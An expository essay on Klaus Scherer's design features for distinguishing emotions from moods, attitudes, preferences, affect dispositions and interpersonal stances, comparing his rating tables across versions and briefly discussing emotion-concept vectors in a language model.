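# How Scherer's design features separate emotions from moods, preferences, attitudes and stances

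## The definition of emotion behind the features

An affective state is any state with a positive or negative character. People have many everyday words for such states and treat most of them as names of emotions, but the states differ considerably. A woman's anger at a remark has a cause she can point to, and it will probably be gone by evening. She may also be gloomy all week, and the gloom need not be about anything. Her fondness for her neighbour persists through months when she hardly thinks about the neighbour. If she is irritable by temperament, she is likely to get angry easily, which can be true of her even while she is laughing. She may be cold towards a former business partner whenever she has to meet him, and this coldness may be a manner that she adopts on purpose and drops when they part.

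In *What are emotions?* (2005), the psychologist Klaus Scherer argued that only the anger among these states is an emotion in the strict sense. He would class the gloom as a mood, the fondness as an attitude, the irritability as an affect disposition and the coldness as an interpersonal stance. He distinguishes the types by graded features, such as how closely a state depends on a particular event and how long it lasts. He describes seven features but divides appraisal (the evaluation of an object or event) into two kinds, so his table gives each type eight ratings.

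Scherer wanted to separate emotions from moods, preferences, attitudes and stances because researchers who use one word for all of them end up arguing about different things. By 1981 a review had collected more than a hundred scientific definitions of emotion, and he thought further counting hopeless. Some of his colleagues had given up on technical definitions and counted as emotions whatever people call emotions. Scherer accepts that psychologists need everyday words because they rely on self-reports, but he wants a technical concept to compare those words with. He had been defending one since 1982, and he derives the design features from it.

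### Five subsystems in one episode

Scherer defines an emotion as an episode of interrelated, synchronized changes in "all or most of the five organismic subsystems". The changes happen because the organism has evaluated an event as relevant to its major concerns. The event may be external, like a thunderstorm or an insult, or internal, like a sudden memory. Scherer calls this a component process definition. The components are the states of the five subsystems, and the process is their coordinated change over time.

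A man on a railway platform gets a hard shove in the back. His information processing subsystem, which evaluates objects and events, contributes the cognitive component of the emotion, or appraisal. He judges that the shove was sudden and put him in danger, that somebody else caused it, probably on purpose, and that he can do something about it. His support subsystem, which regulates the body through hormones and the autonomic nervous system, contributes the bodily symptoms. In this case they are a faster heartbeat, tense muscles and heat in the cheeks.

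The executive subsystem prepares and directs action. Its component is motivational, an action tendency, which here is the man's urge to turn round and confront whoever did it. Scherer's action subsystem is easy to confuse with the executive one, because its function in an emotion is communication. It works through the nerves that control the muscles, and its component is expression in the face and voice. The man's scowl and shout belong here, but his urge to push back belongs to the executive subsystem. The last subsystem, the monitor, tracks the man's internal state and his dealings with his surroundings. Its component is subjective feeling, which here is the anger as he experiences it.

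Now he turns and sees that the person behind him has fainted. His appraisal changes because he realizes nobody meant him any harm, and the other components change with it. He stops scowling and feels an urge to catch the falling stranger instead of confronting him. Scherer considers it essential that the other components depend on appraisal in this way. Appraisal continues throughout the episode, and as its results change, they drive changes in motivation, physiology and expression.

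Each of the five subsystems also works on its own much of the time. A person's heart can speed up on the stairs, or they can frown at small print, without any emotion. Scherer uses this point to answer theorists who treat cognition and emotion as separate systems that interact. He grants that including a cognitive component is the most disputed part of his definition. But if every subsystem, bodily or cognitive, has its own ordinary work, then emotions are distinctive because all the subsystems temporarily work together.

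In a 2015 interview with Andrea Scarantino, *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, Scherer explained why an organism should have such a mechanism. Animals in complicated environments and societies could not manage with fixed links between stimulus and response. On his account, emotion loosens the link by preparing a response almost as fast as a reflex would, while leaving room to revise it as the situation develops. An animal that meets a predator may have to prepare to fight, flee and freeze before it is clear which will work, and this takes all its resources. Afterwards each subsystem has to return to its normal work. This evolutionary argument is fairly speculative (Scherer himself used the word "speculated" when describing how the idea began), but it explains why the definition describes a short, demanding, coordinated event.

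Psychologists agree that emotions have several components, according to David Sander in *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions*. He points out that Paul Ekman, who holds that there is a small set of basic emotions, and James Russell, who holds that people construct emotions out of simpler ingredients, both include expression, physiology and subjective experience. But they differ on how the components are related. Ekman describes a coordinated and organized group of responses, which comes close to Scherer's view. Russell describes various processes that produce the components, the associations among them and the label a person puts on the pattern. A psychologist can therefore accept all of Scherer's components and still doubt that appraisal drives the others or that they change together.

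### Feeling as one component

In ordinary English "feeling" and "emotion" are near synonyms, but Scherer reserves "feeling" for the subjective experience, one of the five components of an emotion. He blames the failure to keep the two apart for a dispute of more than a century over whether bodily changes cause an emotion or result from it. He traces this failure to William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, who asked in 1884 what an emotion is. On the common view, the man on the platform gets angry and his heart races as a result. James wrote instead that the bodily changes follow directly from perceiving the event, and that our feeling of those changes *is* the emotion. Scherer argues that James was really asking what a feeling is.

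Separating feeling from emotion resolves much of the dispute. The man's racing heart can help cause his feeling of anger, as James thought, even though it plays no part in his appraisal that the shove was deliberate. Sander makes this point and adds, in James's favour, that James limited his thesis to emotions with a distinct bodily expression and ten years later described it as a theory of "emotional consciousness". The philosopher John Dewey had read James in much the same way in 1895. He took James to be explaining the peculiar "feel" a person has when angry, which one can single out in thought but which does not exist by itself, rather than the whole state of being angry. Dewey, an early defender of James, therefore drew the distinction that Scherer accuses James of missing. Scherer's accusation fits the wording of 1884, which does equate feeling with emotion, but it fits less well with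 what James was trying to explain.

In Scherer's model, feeling brings together what is happening in the other components so that the organism can regulate them. In the interview with Scarantino, he said that this central representation is often conscious but need not be. Researchers can record a heartbeat or film a face, but he holds that the only way to find out about a person's experience itself is to ask.

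The definition says that an emotion involves changes in all *or most* of the subsystems, and the words "or most" matter for non-human cases. Read literally, they mean that an episode could lack one component, even the feeling, and still qualify as an emotion. One can then ask how far an AI system's states resemble emotions in function and behaviour without first settling whether the system feels anything. The resemblance would still not be easy to achieve, because four components remain, one of which consists of bodily symptoms.

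### The model Scherer borrowed from linguistics

A definition of emotion does not define moods or attitudes, so Scherer turned to the linguist Charles Hockett for a way to characterize them. In *The Origin of Speech* (1960), Hockett wanted to compare human language with the ways animals communicate. He used "basic features of design", properties that any communication system could have or lack, "whether it be a communicative system of humans, of animals or of machines". He needed terms that would fit both humans and animals, which ruled out words, since gibbons have none, and particular signals such as an alarm call.

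Hockett listed thirteen design features. One is semanticity, a fixed association between signals and things in the world. A gibbon's danger call has this feature. A dog's panting may tell a bystander that the dog is hot, but it lacks semanticity because panting is part of being hot. Another feature is displacement, the ability to communicate about what is far away in space or time. Honeybees have it because their dances report distant sources of nectar, but the calls of apes apparently lack it. Discreteness is the use of signals with sharp boundaries. An unclear sound between "pin" and "bin" still counts as one word or the other, whereas a voice can grow angrier by any degree. Hockett then drew up a table of eight systems, from cricket song and the courtship of a small fish to Western music since Bach, and marked which features each one had. Some entries are "limited" or "in part?", and many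 are question marks.

Most of the features also occur outside language. Hockett counted nine of the thirteen in gibbon calls, and bees have displacement, which gibbons lack. Language is distinctive because it has all thirteen. Unlike a definition by a single essence, a profile of features shows in which respects two systems differ, and it can accommodate a system that nobody had in mind when drawing up the list.

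Scherer proposed to treat elements of his own definition of emotion as design features and to rate each type of affective state on them, from very low to very high. Because the features come from a definition of emotion, emotions are bound to score high on most of them, and the other types are described largely by where they score lower. A list that began from moods might have included, for example, how widely a state affects a person's judgments of unrelated things. Hockett's list favours language in the same way, and he openly said that he included only features that were clearly important for language.

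In *Beyond Hockett's 'Design Features of Language'*, Pleyer, Perlman and colleagues acknowledge that Hockett's list has been the default tool for comparing animal communication with language, but argue that it needs rethinking. Hockett's first feature was the use of voice and hearing, yet sign languages are full languages and use neither. He also treated language as static, although it changes constantly as people use it and pass it on. Sign language is a useful warning for anyone who applies Scherer's scheme to machines, because it shows that a property can be present in every example a theorist has looked at and still not be essential. Human evidence alone may not be able to show whether emotion can exist without bodily symptoms, as language can exist without the voice.

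### HUMAINE

Scherer published a first version of his table of ratings in 2000, and he credits the 2005 elaboration to work within HUMAINE, the Human-Machine Interaction Network on Emotions. The network's purpose was to prepare for the development of "emotion-oriented systems", meaning systems that could register, model or influence human emotional states. The European Union funded it, and Cowie and Schröder (2005) give its term as January 2004 to December 2007. The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists a coordinator in Belfast and 28 participants, one of them in Geneva, where Scherer held his chair.

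*Developing a Consistent View on Emotion-oriented Computing* (Schröder and Cowie, 2006) gives the example of an automatic booking service that will not please the customer if it announces in a cheerful voice that the flight is full. Members of the HUMAINE network worked on detecting emotion in faces, speech and physiological signals, on animated characters that could express it, and on building emotion into the architecture of artificial agents. They soon had trouble with terminology, because experts disagreed about what "emotion" covered and recordings of natural conversation were full of mild and mixed states that theories of intense emotion described badly. The network's theory group therefore set out to write a glossary that would distinguish the types of affective phenomena in terms engineers could use.

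Scherer's features served that purpose well. But the engineers were mainly interested in the human user's emotions, and when they gave an agent emotions of its own, they designed the mechanism themselves. Nobody designed an emotional mechanism into present-day language models, so researchers have to look for one after the models are built.

### Language models and emotion vectors

A language model is a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *context window* is the stretch of text it can take into account, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. In *post-training*, developers teach it to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their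 Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character the author is writing. They also suggest that a model might represent emotions because this makes text easier to predict, such as what an angry customer will write next.

At every token, each of the network's many layers computes a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, called a vector. A *probe* measures how far the activations point in a given direction. *Steering* means adding the vector to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing whether the output changes. Probing can show that a representation is present when a behaviour occurs, but steering is needed to show that the representation contributes to the behaviour.

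Sofroniew and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for such directions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew up a list of 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". The model itself then wrote short stories in which a character experiences the emotion in question, twelve on each of a hundred topics, which makes 1,200 stories per word. The researchers fed in the stories and recorded the activations, starting from the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to become apparent. If **a**(e) is the average activation over all the stories for emotion *e*, the emotion vector is

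**v**(e) = **a**(e) − **m**

where **m** is the mean of these averages across the different emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, for instance that they are stories and that somebody in them feels something, and leaves what is specific to desperation or calm. As a further precaution the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and removed those directions from the vectors.

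A vector made in this way represents an emotion *concept*. It comes from stories about invented characters, and nothing in the procedure ties it to a state of the model. The researchers point out that the same method would produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which hardly apply to a language model. Finding a vector for fear is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything like fear, and the interesting question is how the model uses the vector.

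Sofroniew and colleagues call the behaviour they went on to study "functional emotions". These are patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of humans under the influence of an emotion, and mediated by underlying representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. The disclaimer about subjective experience concerns what Scherer calls the feeling component of emotion, and his other four components remain open to investigation.

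They also use the word "emotion" more loosely than Scherer does. Their vectors include ones for "loving" and "hostile", but Scherer classes love as an attitude and gives "hostile" as an example of an affect disposition.

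## The seven features and the profile of each affective type

Scherer took his seven features from his definition of emotion, so each is a property that a state needs in order to prepare an organism for an important event.

- *Event focus* is the degree to which a state depends on a specific event, which may be a thunderstorm, another person's behaviour, one's own blunder or a memory.
- *Appraisal* is the evaluation behind the state, and it is intrinsic when it concerns an object's own qualities and transactional when it concerns what an event does for the person's current needs, desires or goals.
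- *Response synchronization* is the degree to which bodily symptoms, action tendencies, expression and feeling change together with the appraisal.
- *Rapidity of change* is how quickly the state shifts when new information comes in or the person reconsiders.
- *Behavioural impact* is how strongly the state affects what the person does, for instance by interrupting one activity and giving her a new goal.
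- *Intensity* is the strength of the responses and of the experience that accompanies them.
- *Duration* is how long the state lasts.

Scherer distinguishes intrinsic from transactional appraisal. Intrinsic appraisal rests on preferences that may be inborn, as for sweetness, or learned, as for bittersweet foods. Honey, for example, tastes pleasant to most people, including someone who has just decided to give up sugar. Transactional appraisal depends on what a person wants at the time, so a hungry child may welcome a jar of honey that the person giving up sugar would rather not have around.

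The features are not independent. Scherer infers that an emotion has to be short because it takes up most of an organism's resources, whereas a mild state uses few and can last for days. He therefore expects high synchronization and high intensity to go with short duration, so finding all three in the same episode is weaker evidence of an emotion than three independent features would be.

### The ratings

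Scherer rates seven types of affective state on the features in a table, with a separate column for each kind of appraisal. The ratings are very low (VL), low (L), medium (M), high (H) and very high (VH). One cell has MH, which his key does not explain but presumably means between medium and high.

| Type | Event focus | Intrinsic appraisal | Transactional appraisal | Synchronization | Rapidity of change | Behavioural impact | Intensity | Duration |
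|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian emotions | VH | M | VH | VH | VH | VH | H | L |
| Aesthetic emotions | H | VH | L | MH | H | L | L–M | L |
| Interpersonal stances | H | L | L | L | VH | H | M | M |
| Affect dispositions | VL | L | VL | VL | VL | L | L | VH |
| Moods | L | M | L | L | M | H | M | H |
| Attitudes | VL | L | L | VL | L | L | M | H |
| Preferences | VL | VH | M | VL | VL | M | L | M |

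The ratings are Scherer's judgments of what is typical for each type, not measurements, and he calls the table an attempt to specify the profiles. He also revised the table over time. The 2000 version, which he reprinted in a 2003 article on the voice, has five types and a single column for appraisal, and it counts preferences as attitudes. In *Which Emotions Can be Induced by Music?* (2004), Scherer gave preferences their own row and split appraisal into two columns. He also divided the emotions, because he doubted that what people feel at a concert is the same kind of thing as anger or fear.

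### Utilitarian and aesthetic emotions

The utilitarian emotions are the ones psychologists usually study, such as anger, fear, joy, disgust, sadness, shame and guilt. Scherer calls them "utilitarian" because they help a person adapt to events with important consequences for her wellbeing. Fear prepares her to run away, grief helps her recover and reorient herself after a loss, pride strengthens her motivation, and guilt can lead her to make amends.

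This type is rated "very high" in five of the eight columns, and it is the only type rated "very high" for transactional appraisal or synchronization. For example, a person is afraid because something threatens what she needs or cares about, and most of her subsystems then respond together.

Aesthetic emotions include being moved, awe, wonder, fascination and rapture. They rate very high on intrinsic appraisal and low on transactional appraisal. Scherer cites Immanuel Kant's description of aesthetic experience as disinterested pleasure. Someone admiring a painting does not consider whether it will feed her or further her plans. People still report bodily symptoms such as goose pimples, shivers and moist eyes, but these are diffuse and do not prepare them for any particular action, whereas an angry person's tense muscles do.

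The same concert can produce either a utilitarian or an aesthetic emotion. In an example from Scherer, a man saves up to hear a famous singer in one of his favourite operas, but the singer is badly prepared. His disappointment and irritation are utilitarian emotions because the performance has frustrated one of his goals. If the singer had been in good form, the music itself might have moved him, and that would have been an aesthetic emotion. The type depends on what he appraises, so knowing only that music caused an emotion is not enough to identify its type.

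### Preferences, attitudes and love

A preference is a relatively stable judgment of liking or disliking something, or of liking it more than something else. Preferences and aesthetic emotions both rate very high on intrinsic appraisal, the feature that most distinguishes preferences from the other non-emotional types. A woman who prefers tea to coffee evaluates the taste much the same way whether or not she is thirsty. The preference gives her an unspecific positive feeling and inclines her to choose tea, but it causes hardly any bodily response. Scherer separates aesthetic emotions from preferences because they involve a more comprehensive appraisal and a stronger feeling, and can produce bodily changes.

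Attitudes are relatively enduring beliefs and predispositions towards specific objects or persons. Scherer follows social psychologists in dividing them into cognitive, affective and behavioural components. A tenant who hates her landlord may believe he is dishonest, have negative feelings about him and tend to avoid him. These components resemble three components of an emotion, which helps explain why people confuse the two. But the tenant's attitude persists while she is asleep or thinking about something else, and it needs no event to set it off. It becomes more salient when she meets the landlord or thinks about him. Even then, circumstances often override her tendency to avoid him, for example when she needs him to mend the boiler.

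Scherer gives hating, valuing and desiring as examples of the states that a salient attitude brings about. He also proposes, while admitting that it may seem prosaic, to treat love as an attitude towards a person with a very strong positive affective component, because of how long it lasts. A man who loves his daughter does so for years, even while he is busy with other things. Emotions arise when he thinks of her or sees her. He may be frightened if she is late home, and relieved when he hears her key in the door. Both emotions are episodes with an event, a transactional appraisal and strong synchronization, and he would not have had either if he did not love her.

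This proposal is less radical than it may appear. Scherer denies that the lasting bond of love is an emotion, but he does not deny that people have brief feelings of love. His Geneva Affect Label Coder, which sorts people's free descriptions of their feelings into 36 categories, includes the category "feeling love", with keywords such as "affection", "fond" and "tender". People who call love an emotion may mean this brief feeling, in which case they and Scherer need not disagree.

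A more serious difficulty is that the table does not clearly separate attitudes from affect dispositions. Their ratings are the same in four columns and one step apart in the other four, which makes them the most similar pair. Scherer himself classes love as an attitude and then describes it as a long-term affective disposition. Yet loving one's daughter differs from being an affectionate person in that the attitude has a particular object, and none of the features records this. Event focus comes closest, but it concerns what triggers a state, and a state can be about someone without any event having triggered it.

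### Moods and affect dispositions

A mood is a diffuse state in which certain feelings predominate for hours or even days and affect how a person experiences things and behaves. Scherer's examples are being cheerful, gloomy, listless, depressed or buoyant. Moods often arise without a cause the person can identify. Low event focus is therefore the main feature that distinguishes moods from emotions, but it does not distinguish them from attitudes, preferences or dispositions, which score even lower. Moods differ from these three types in their behavioural impact, which Scherer rates high.

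An affect disposition is a stable personality trait or behaviour tendency with a strong affective core, such as being nervous, anxious, irritable, reckless, morose or jealous. A person with such a disposition has certain moods more often than other people do, or reacts with certain emotions on slight provocation. It is the only affective type rated "very high" for duration. Scherer includes emotional disorders here. A depressed mood is normal, but being depressed all the time may be a sign of an illness that needs treatment.

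There is some evidence that such dispositions exist. Scherer, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Appraisal Bias and Emotion Dispositions Are Risk Factors for Depression*, describe an earlier survey of 1,242 people living in Switzerland. Respondents rated how often they had felt each of 14 emotions in the past months, then reported an event that had aroused an emotion in them the day before. For people who felt a given emotion frequently, the odds of having felt it the day before were about three times as high. This is a strong effect, given how much a single day's emotions depend on that day's events. However, both answers relied on the respondent's memory, and people who think of themselves as irritable may also be better at remembering yesterday's irritations.

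Scherer and colleagues also suggest where a disposition might come from. If a woman habitually underestimates her ability to cope with bad events, she will appraise many situations as hopeless or threatening and so be sad or worried more often than she has reason to be. In data on 4,859 participants in a Swiss household survey, a low estimate of one's coping ability was associated with frequent sadness and worry, which were in turn associated with frequent depression and anxiety. The data come from a single year and cannot show which of these came first. The hypothesis is compatible with the 2005 table, which gives dispositions a very low rating for transactional appraisal because being morose is not itself a response to an appraised event. A morose person can still appraise events in a characteristic way, which would explain the emotions he has.

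### Interpersonal stances

An interpersonal stance is an affective style that colours how one person deals with another in a particular situation. It may develop spontaneously, or the person may adopt it for a purpose. Scherer's examples are being polite, distant, cold, warm, supportive or contemptuous. A receptionist can be warm with one guest and immediately be coolly formal with another, so stances rate very high for rapidity of change, as high as utilitarian emotions.

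Stances are unusual in scoring high on event focus but low on both kinds of appraisal. Scherer explains that an event, typically an encounter with a certain person, often triggers a stance, but that spontaneous appraisal shapes the stance less than one's dispositions, attitude to that person and, above all, strategic intentions. A receptionist may be warm to a guest because she wants the guest to come back, or because her employer insists on it. The high rating for event focus fits poorly with Scherer's definition of that feature, which contrasts states anchored in an event with those that result from "a strategic or intentional decision". By that definition, a deliberately adopted stance should score low. He seems to have rated the encounter that starts the stance and left out the strategy. The table has no column for strategy, so it omits the property he considers most characteristic of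 stances.

People can recognize a stance even when they cannot understand what the speaker is saying. Scherer describes a 1984 experiment that used recorded conversations between civil servants and citizens. He and his colleagues made the words unintelligible by several methods, such as filtering out the high frequencies or cutting up the recording and splicing it in random order. Judges could still detect politeness when the researchers combined all the methods. The judges were picking up a manner of speaking, and the experiment doesn't show whether the civil servants felt friendly towards the citizens.

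### An irritable man at a meeting

One person can have four of these states within an hour, all with nearly the same name. Suppose Paul has been irritable for as long as his colleagues have known him. His irritability is a disposition, which means only that he loses his temper more easily than most people. He has this disposition even on his good days.

On Tuesday he wakes up in an irritable mood, for no reason he can think of. All morning he finds fault with things that would not normally bother him, such as the coffee, the traffic and an email. None of these things caused the mood, and removing any one of them would not end it. Unlike the disposition, the mood will probably be gone by Thursday, and it has a greater effect on what he does today.

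At ten o'clock Paul meets Anna, whom he has disliked for years. In a similar case, Scherer remarks that an irritable person is somewhat more likely than an agreeable one to adopt a hostile stance towards someone he dislikes. Paul is curt with Anna and does not look at her when she speaks. When a friend looks in, Paul is pleasant for half a minute, then curt again. His mood could not have changed that fast. His hostility is a stance he takes in dealing with Anna, and he can suspend it.

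Then Anna presents a piece of Paul's work as her own, and he gets angry. He is reacting to an event that damages something he cares about. Within a second or two, his heart speeds up, his face reddens, his voice rises and he wants to interrupt her. If Anna's next slide clearly credits him, the anger may subside almost as quickly, leaving him with the mood he brought to the meeting and possibly the hostile manner as well.

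In the table, a stance and a utilitarian emotion are at most one step apart in six of the eight columns. In the other two, transactional appraisal and synchronization, the stance is low and the emotion very high. Curtness and anger can therefore look much alike, and someone watching Paul through a glass door would have trouble saying when his hostility turned into anger. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know how Paul appraised Anna's slide and whether the rest of his body was reacting too.

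The vocabulary also does little to separate the types. Scherer warns that "irritable" and "anxious" can refer to a disposition or to a momentary mood or emotion, and that researchers have to specify which they mean. He lists "irritable" as a mood in his 2003 and 2004 tables but as a disposition in 2005. He also lists "hostile" as a disposition in 2005, although he uses hostility as his example of a stance. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues have the same ambiguity, since the one for "hostile" could correspond to the concept of a trait, a manner or a passing state.

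### Moods in the text and in the table

The text of Scherer's 2005 article differs from its table in places. In the text he describes moods as low in intensity, with little impact on behaviour, but in the table he rates their intensity medium and their behavioural impact high. The discrepancy in behavioural impact is large, since "high" is one step below the rating for anger and fear.

This is unlikely to be a misprint, because Scherer had given the same two ratings in 2004, in a table that also defines mood as "of low intensity". In the 2000 version, as Scherer reprinted it, moods have medium to high intensity and a medium impact on behaviour. So within five years he described the effect of moods on behaviour as medium, high and small. The grid in Scherer (2022), *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic*, gives moods weak action tendencies, which is closer to the 2005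 prose.

One can partly reconcile the two descriptions. Paul's bad mood on Tuesday morning affected nearly everything he did, but it did not make him do anything dramatic. Scherer explains behavioural impact as the power to interrupt an activity and impose a new goal, and in that sense a mood has little impact. If the term instead means the share of a person's behaviour that the state influences, a mood's impact may well be high. Scherer's definition of mood, on which moods affect "the experience and behavior of a person", suggests that he had the second meaning in mind at least some of the time. But the rows can be compared only if the feature means the same thing in each of them, so anyone who applies it has to choose one meaning.

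Attitudes and preferences raise smaller problems of the same kind. Scherer writes that the intensity of attitudes is generally weak, but rates it medium. He also writes that preferences have low behavioural impact, apart from tendencies to approach or avoid, but rates that medium too. The event focus rating for preferences is stranger, because it went from very high in 2004 to very low in 2005. The word "preference" probably covers both a lasting liking, such as a woman's liking for tea, which needs no event, and a reaction to an event, such as her brief pleasure when somebody brings her a cup. The 2004 rating fits the reaction and the 2005 rating fits the lasting liking, although the 2005 text still refers to states that arise when a person encounters an attractive or aversive stimulus. The same ambiguity may explain why preferences are rated only medium in duration, below moods, when a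 liking for tea can last a lifetime.

### How far a mood is from an emotion

Ratings on a common scale invite the question of how far apart two profiles are. Scherer did not calculate distances between the seven types, so the following arithmetic is only an illustration and is not his. Let VL count as 1, L as 2, M as 3, H as 4 and VH as 5, and place MH and L–M halfway between their neighbours. The distance between types *A* and *B* is then the sum of the absolute differences over the eight columns:

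d(*A*, *B*) = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*₈ − *b*₈|

The distance between two profiles can range from 0, if they are identical, to 32. Moods and utilitarian emotions differ by 3, 0, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in column order, so their distance is 15. The middle column below gives each type's distance from moods on the published ratings. The last column gives the distance when moods are rated low on both intensity and behavioural impact, as in Scherer's prose, and all other ratings are unchanged.

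| Type | Distance from moods, ratings of the 2005 table | Distance with moods low in intensity and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 6 | 5 |
| Interpersonal stances | 6 | 9 |
| Affect dispositions | 10 | 7 |
| Preferences | 10 | 9 |
| Aesthetic emotions | 11 | 9 |
| Utilitarian emotions | 15 | 18 |

Moods are far from utilitarian emotions on both sets of ratings, but they are close to other types. Showing that a state is not an emotion therefore does not show that it is a mood. A researcher needs further evidence to decide among the five remaining types, which include moods. This applies to a language model's persistent tone as much as to a person's manner. If the tone has no identifiable cause and shows little synchronization, it is not an emotion in Scherer's sense, but it could resemble an attitude or a disposition as closely as a mood, and it might not fit any of the types well.

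The discrepancy between the text and the table also affects how close each type is to moods. With the ratings published in the table, attitudes and stances are equally close to moods. With the ratings from the text, stances are almost twice as far from moods as attitudes are, and dispositions are closer than stances. Whether a lasting tone is more like a mood or a stance may therefore depend partly on what one means by the behavioural impact of a mood.

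Strictly speaking, ratings like these cannot be added, because they are ordinal. They give an order but not the size of the steps, so the step from very low to low may not equal the step from high to very high. Attitudes and stances tie at 6 if all steps count equally, but attitudes lead 8 to 6 if the lowest step counts double, and stances lead 7 to 6 if the highest step does. The sums also count appraisal twice, because it has two columns, and every other feature once, and they treat features that tend to occur together as if they were independent.

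Moods are more than twice as far from utilitarian emotions as from stances, whatever the size of the steps between ratings, as long as the steps are the same in every column and the published ratings are correct.

Better numbers would have to come from many raters. Scherer proposes a way to collect such ratings for emotion words. Native speakers would imagine a person whom observers agree in calling "irritated", for example, and rate the typical event, the person's appraisal of it, the responses in each component, and the intensity and duration of the experience. If the raters agreed well enough, researchers could compare the resulting profiles statistically, including across languages. He did not apply this procedure to the seven types in his table.

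## The 2022 revision and the kind of definition it offers

In his 2022 article on theory convergence, Scherer repeats Walter Mischel's quip that psychologists avoid using each other's theories. He suspects that theories of emotion differ partly because theorists start from different definitions, often without stating them. So he revised his grid of features and offered it to the whole field as a working definition of emotion. The ratings were still his own, and some contradict those he gave in 2005.

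### The grids of 2000 and 2022

Scherer's first grid, in the 2000 chapter *Psychological Models of Emotion*, has five types and seven features. He wrote the ratings as plus signs. They appear below in words, in the form he reprinted in 2003.

| Type | Intensity | Duration | Synchronization | Event focus | Appraisal | Rapidity of change | Behavioural impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | high–very high | medium | very high | very high | very high | very high | very high |
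| Moods | medium–high | high | medium | medium | medium | high | medium |
| Interpersonal stances | medium–high | medium–high | medium | high | medium | very high | high |
| Attitudes | low–high | high–very high | low | low | medium | low–medium | medium |
| Personality traits | low–medium | very high | low | low | low | low | medium |

Scherer adapted the 2022 grid from this one, not from the 2005 table. It has the same five types but twelve features. ("Weak" duration means that a state is short.)

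| Feature | Emotions | Moods | Interpersonal stances | Attitudes | Affect dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event focus | strong | weak–medium | weak | none | none |
| Appraisal | strong | weak | weak | weak | none |
| Action tendencies | weak–strong | weak | medium | weak | weak |
| Physiological responses | weak–strong | weak | none–medium | none–weak | none–weak |
| Motor expression | weak–strong | weak | none–medium | none–medium | none–weak |
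| Synchronization | medium–strong | weak | weak | none | none |
| Feeling | strong | weak–medium | weak–medium | weak–medium | none |
| Verbalization | none–medium | none–strong | none–medium | none–weak | none–weak |
| Intensity | medium–strong | weak–medium | weak–medium | none–medium | none–weak |
| Duration | weak | medium | weak–strong | medium–strong | strong |
| Rapidity of change | strong | weak–medium | weak | none–weak | none |
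| Regulation potential | weak–medium | weak–medium | weak | none–medium | none |

Some of the changes from the 2005 version return to the 2000 version. Preferences are no longer a separate category. Utilitarian and aesthetic emotions form a single type again, and "awestruck" now appears among the examples next to "angry" and "fearful". Appraisal is a single feature, so the grid no longer separates intrinsic from transactional appraisal, the distinction that set aesthetic emotions apart from anger and fear in 2005.

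Six of the features are new. Action tendencies, physiological responses, motor expression and feeling now each have a row, whereas the 2005 table covered the components of an emotion mainly through synchronization. A researcher can therefore record which components a state has as well as whether they change together. The other two new features are verbalization, or putting the state into words, and regulation potential. Scherer does not define regulation potential, but it presumably means how far a person can control the state.

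Scherer argues that an emotion does not need a name, since a definition that required one would exclude infants and animals. Accordingly, the ratings for verbalization start at "none" for every type, and their ranges all overlap. Whether someone talks about a state, or how fluently, therefore does not indicate what type of state it is. The same caution applies to language models, which can describe any state in words.

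The 2022 revision replaces "behavioural impact" with action tendencies. This removes the ambiguity that let a mood such as Paul's rate either high or low on behavioural impact, but it also leaves the grid without a measure of how widely a mood influences behaviour.

The 2022 key introduces another ambiguity. A single plus sign means "rarely" or "weak", and three mean "often" or "strong". A mood that is rarely connected to an event and one that is only weakly connected to an event would therefore get the same rating.

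### Moods and stances on the two grids

The most surprising changes concern interpersonal stances. In 2000 and 2005, Scherer rated them high on event focus and very high on rapidity of change. In 2022 he rated them weak on both, while he rated moods weak to medium. The key could explain part of the drop, because one plus sign meant "medium" in 2000 and "weak" in 2022. But Scherer also cut the number of plus signs from two to one for event focus and from three to one for rapidity.

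Scherer gives no reason for the changed ratings, so any explanation is a guess. A stance that someone adopts on purpose does not fit the 2005 definition of event focus, so the lower rating may be a correction. The older rating for rapidity fits a receptionist who switches from warm to cool when the next guest arrives, but Scherer also describes a stance as a style that a person may keep up throughout an interaction, which fits the newer rating.

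Suppose a customer snaps at a pharmacist, and she is cold to him until he leaves ten minutes later, when she becomes as friendly as before. Her coldness has a clear trigger and ends abruptly. Each of these facts suggests a stance on the 2005 ratings but slightly favours a mood on the 2022 ratings. Yet hardly anyone would say she was in a mood, because she was cold to one person and probably would not have been cold to anybody else. Her coldness is a stance because it is part of how she deals with that customer. Scherer's definition of a stance includes this condition, but none of his grids lists it as a feature.

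Many of the 2022 ratings are ranges, so two types can be compared by counting the features on which their ratings do not overlap, although this count is not Scherer's. Emotions and moods do not overlap on six of the twelve features, and emotions and stances do not overlap on five. Moods are separate from attitudes on only two features, event focus and synchronization, and from stances on only one, action tendencies. In 2005, by contrast, event focus and rapidity of change accounted for most of the distance between moods and stances.

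The 2022 grid separates emotions fairly well from every other type, since they differ from each on at least five features. It also clearly separates dispositions from moods and from stances, with seven differing features in each case. But it does poorly at distinguishing moods, stances and attitudes from one another, or attitudes from dispositions. A researcher with a borderline case should state which version she is using. To choose between a mood and a stance, she will also need evidence that neither version requires, such as whether the state disappears when the person turns to somebody else.

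### A cluster of features with a common cause

On the strictest view of scientific definition, all members of a kind must share a set of features. Emotions are hard to define this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that surprise has a typical facial expression but regret has none, and that rage involves a strong motivation to act but sadness does not.

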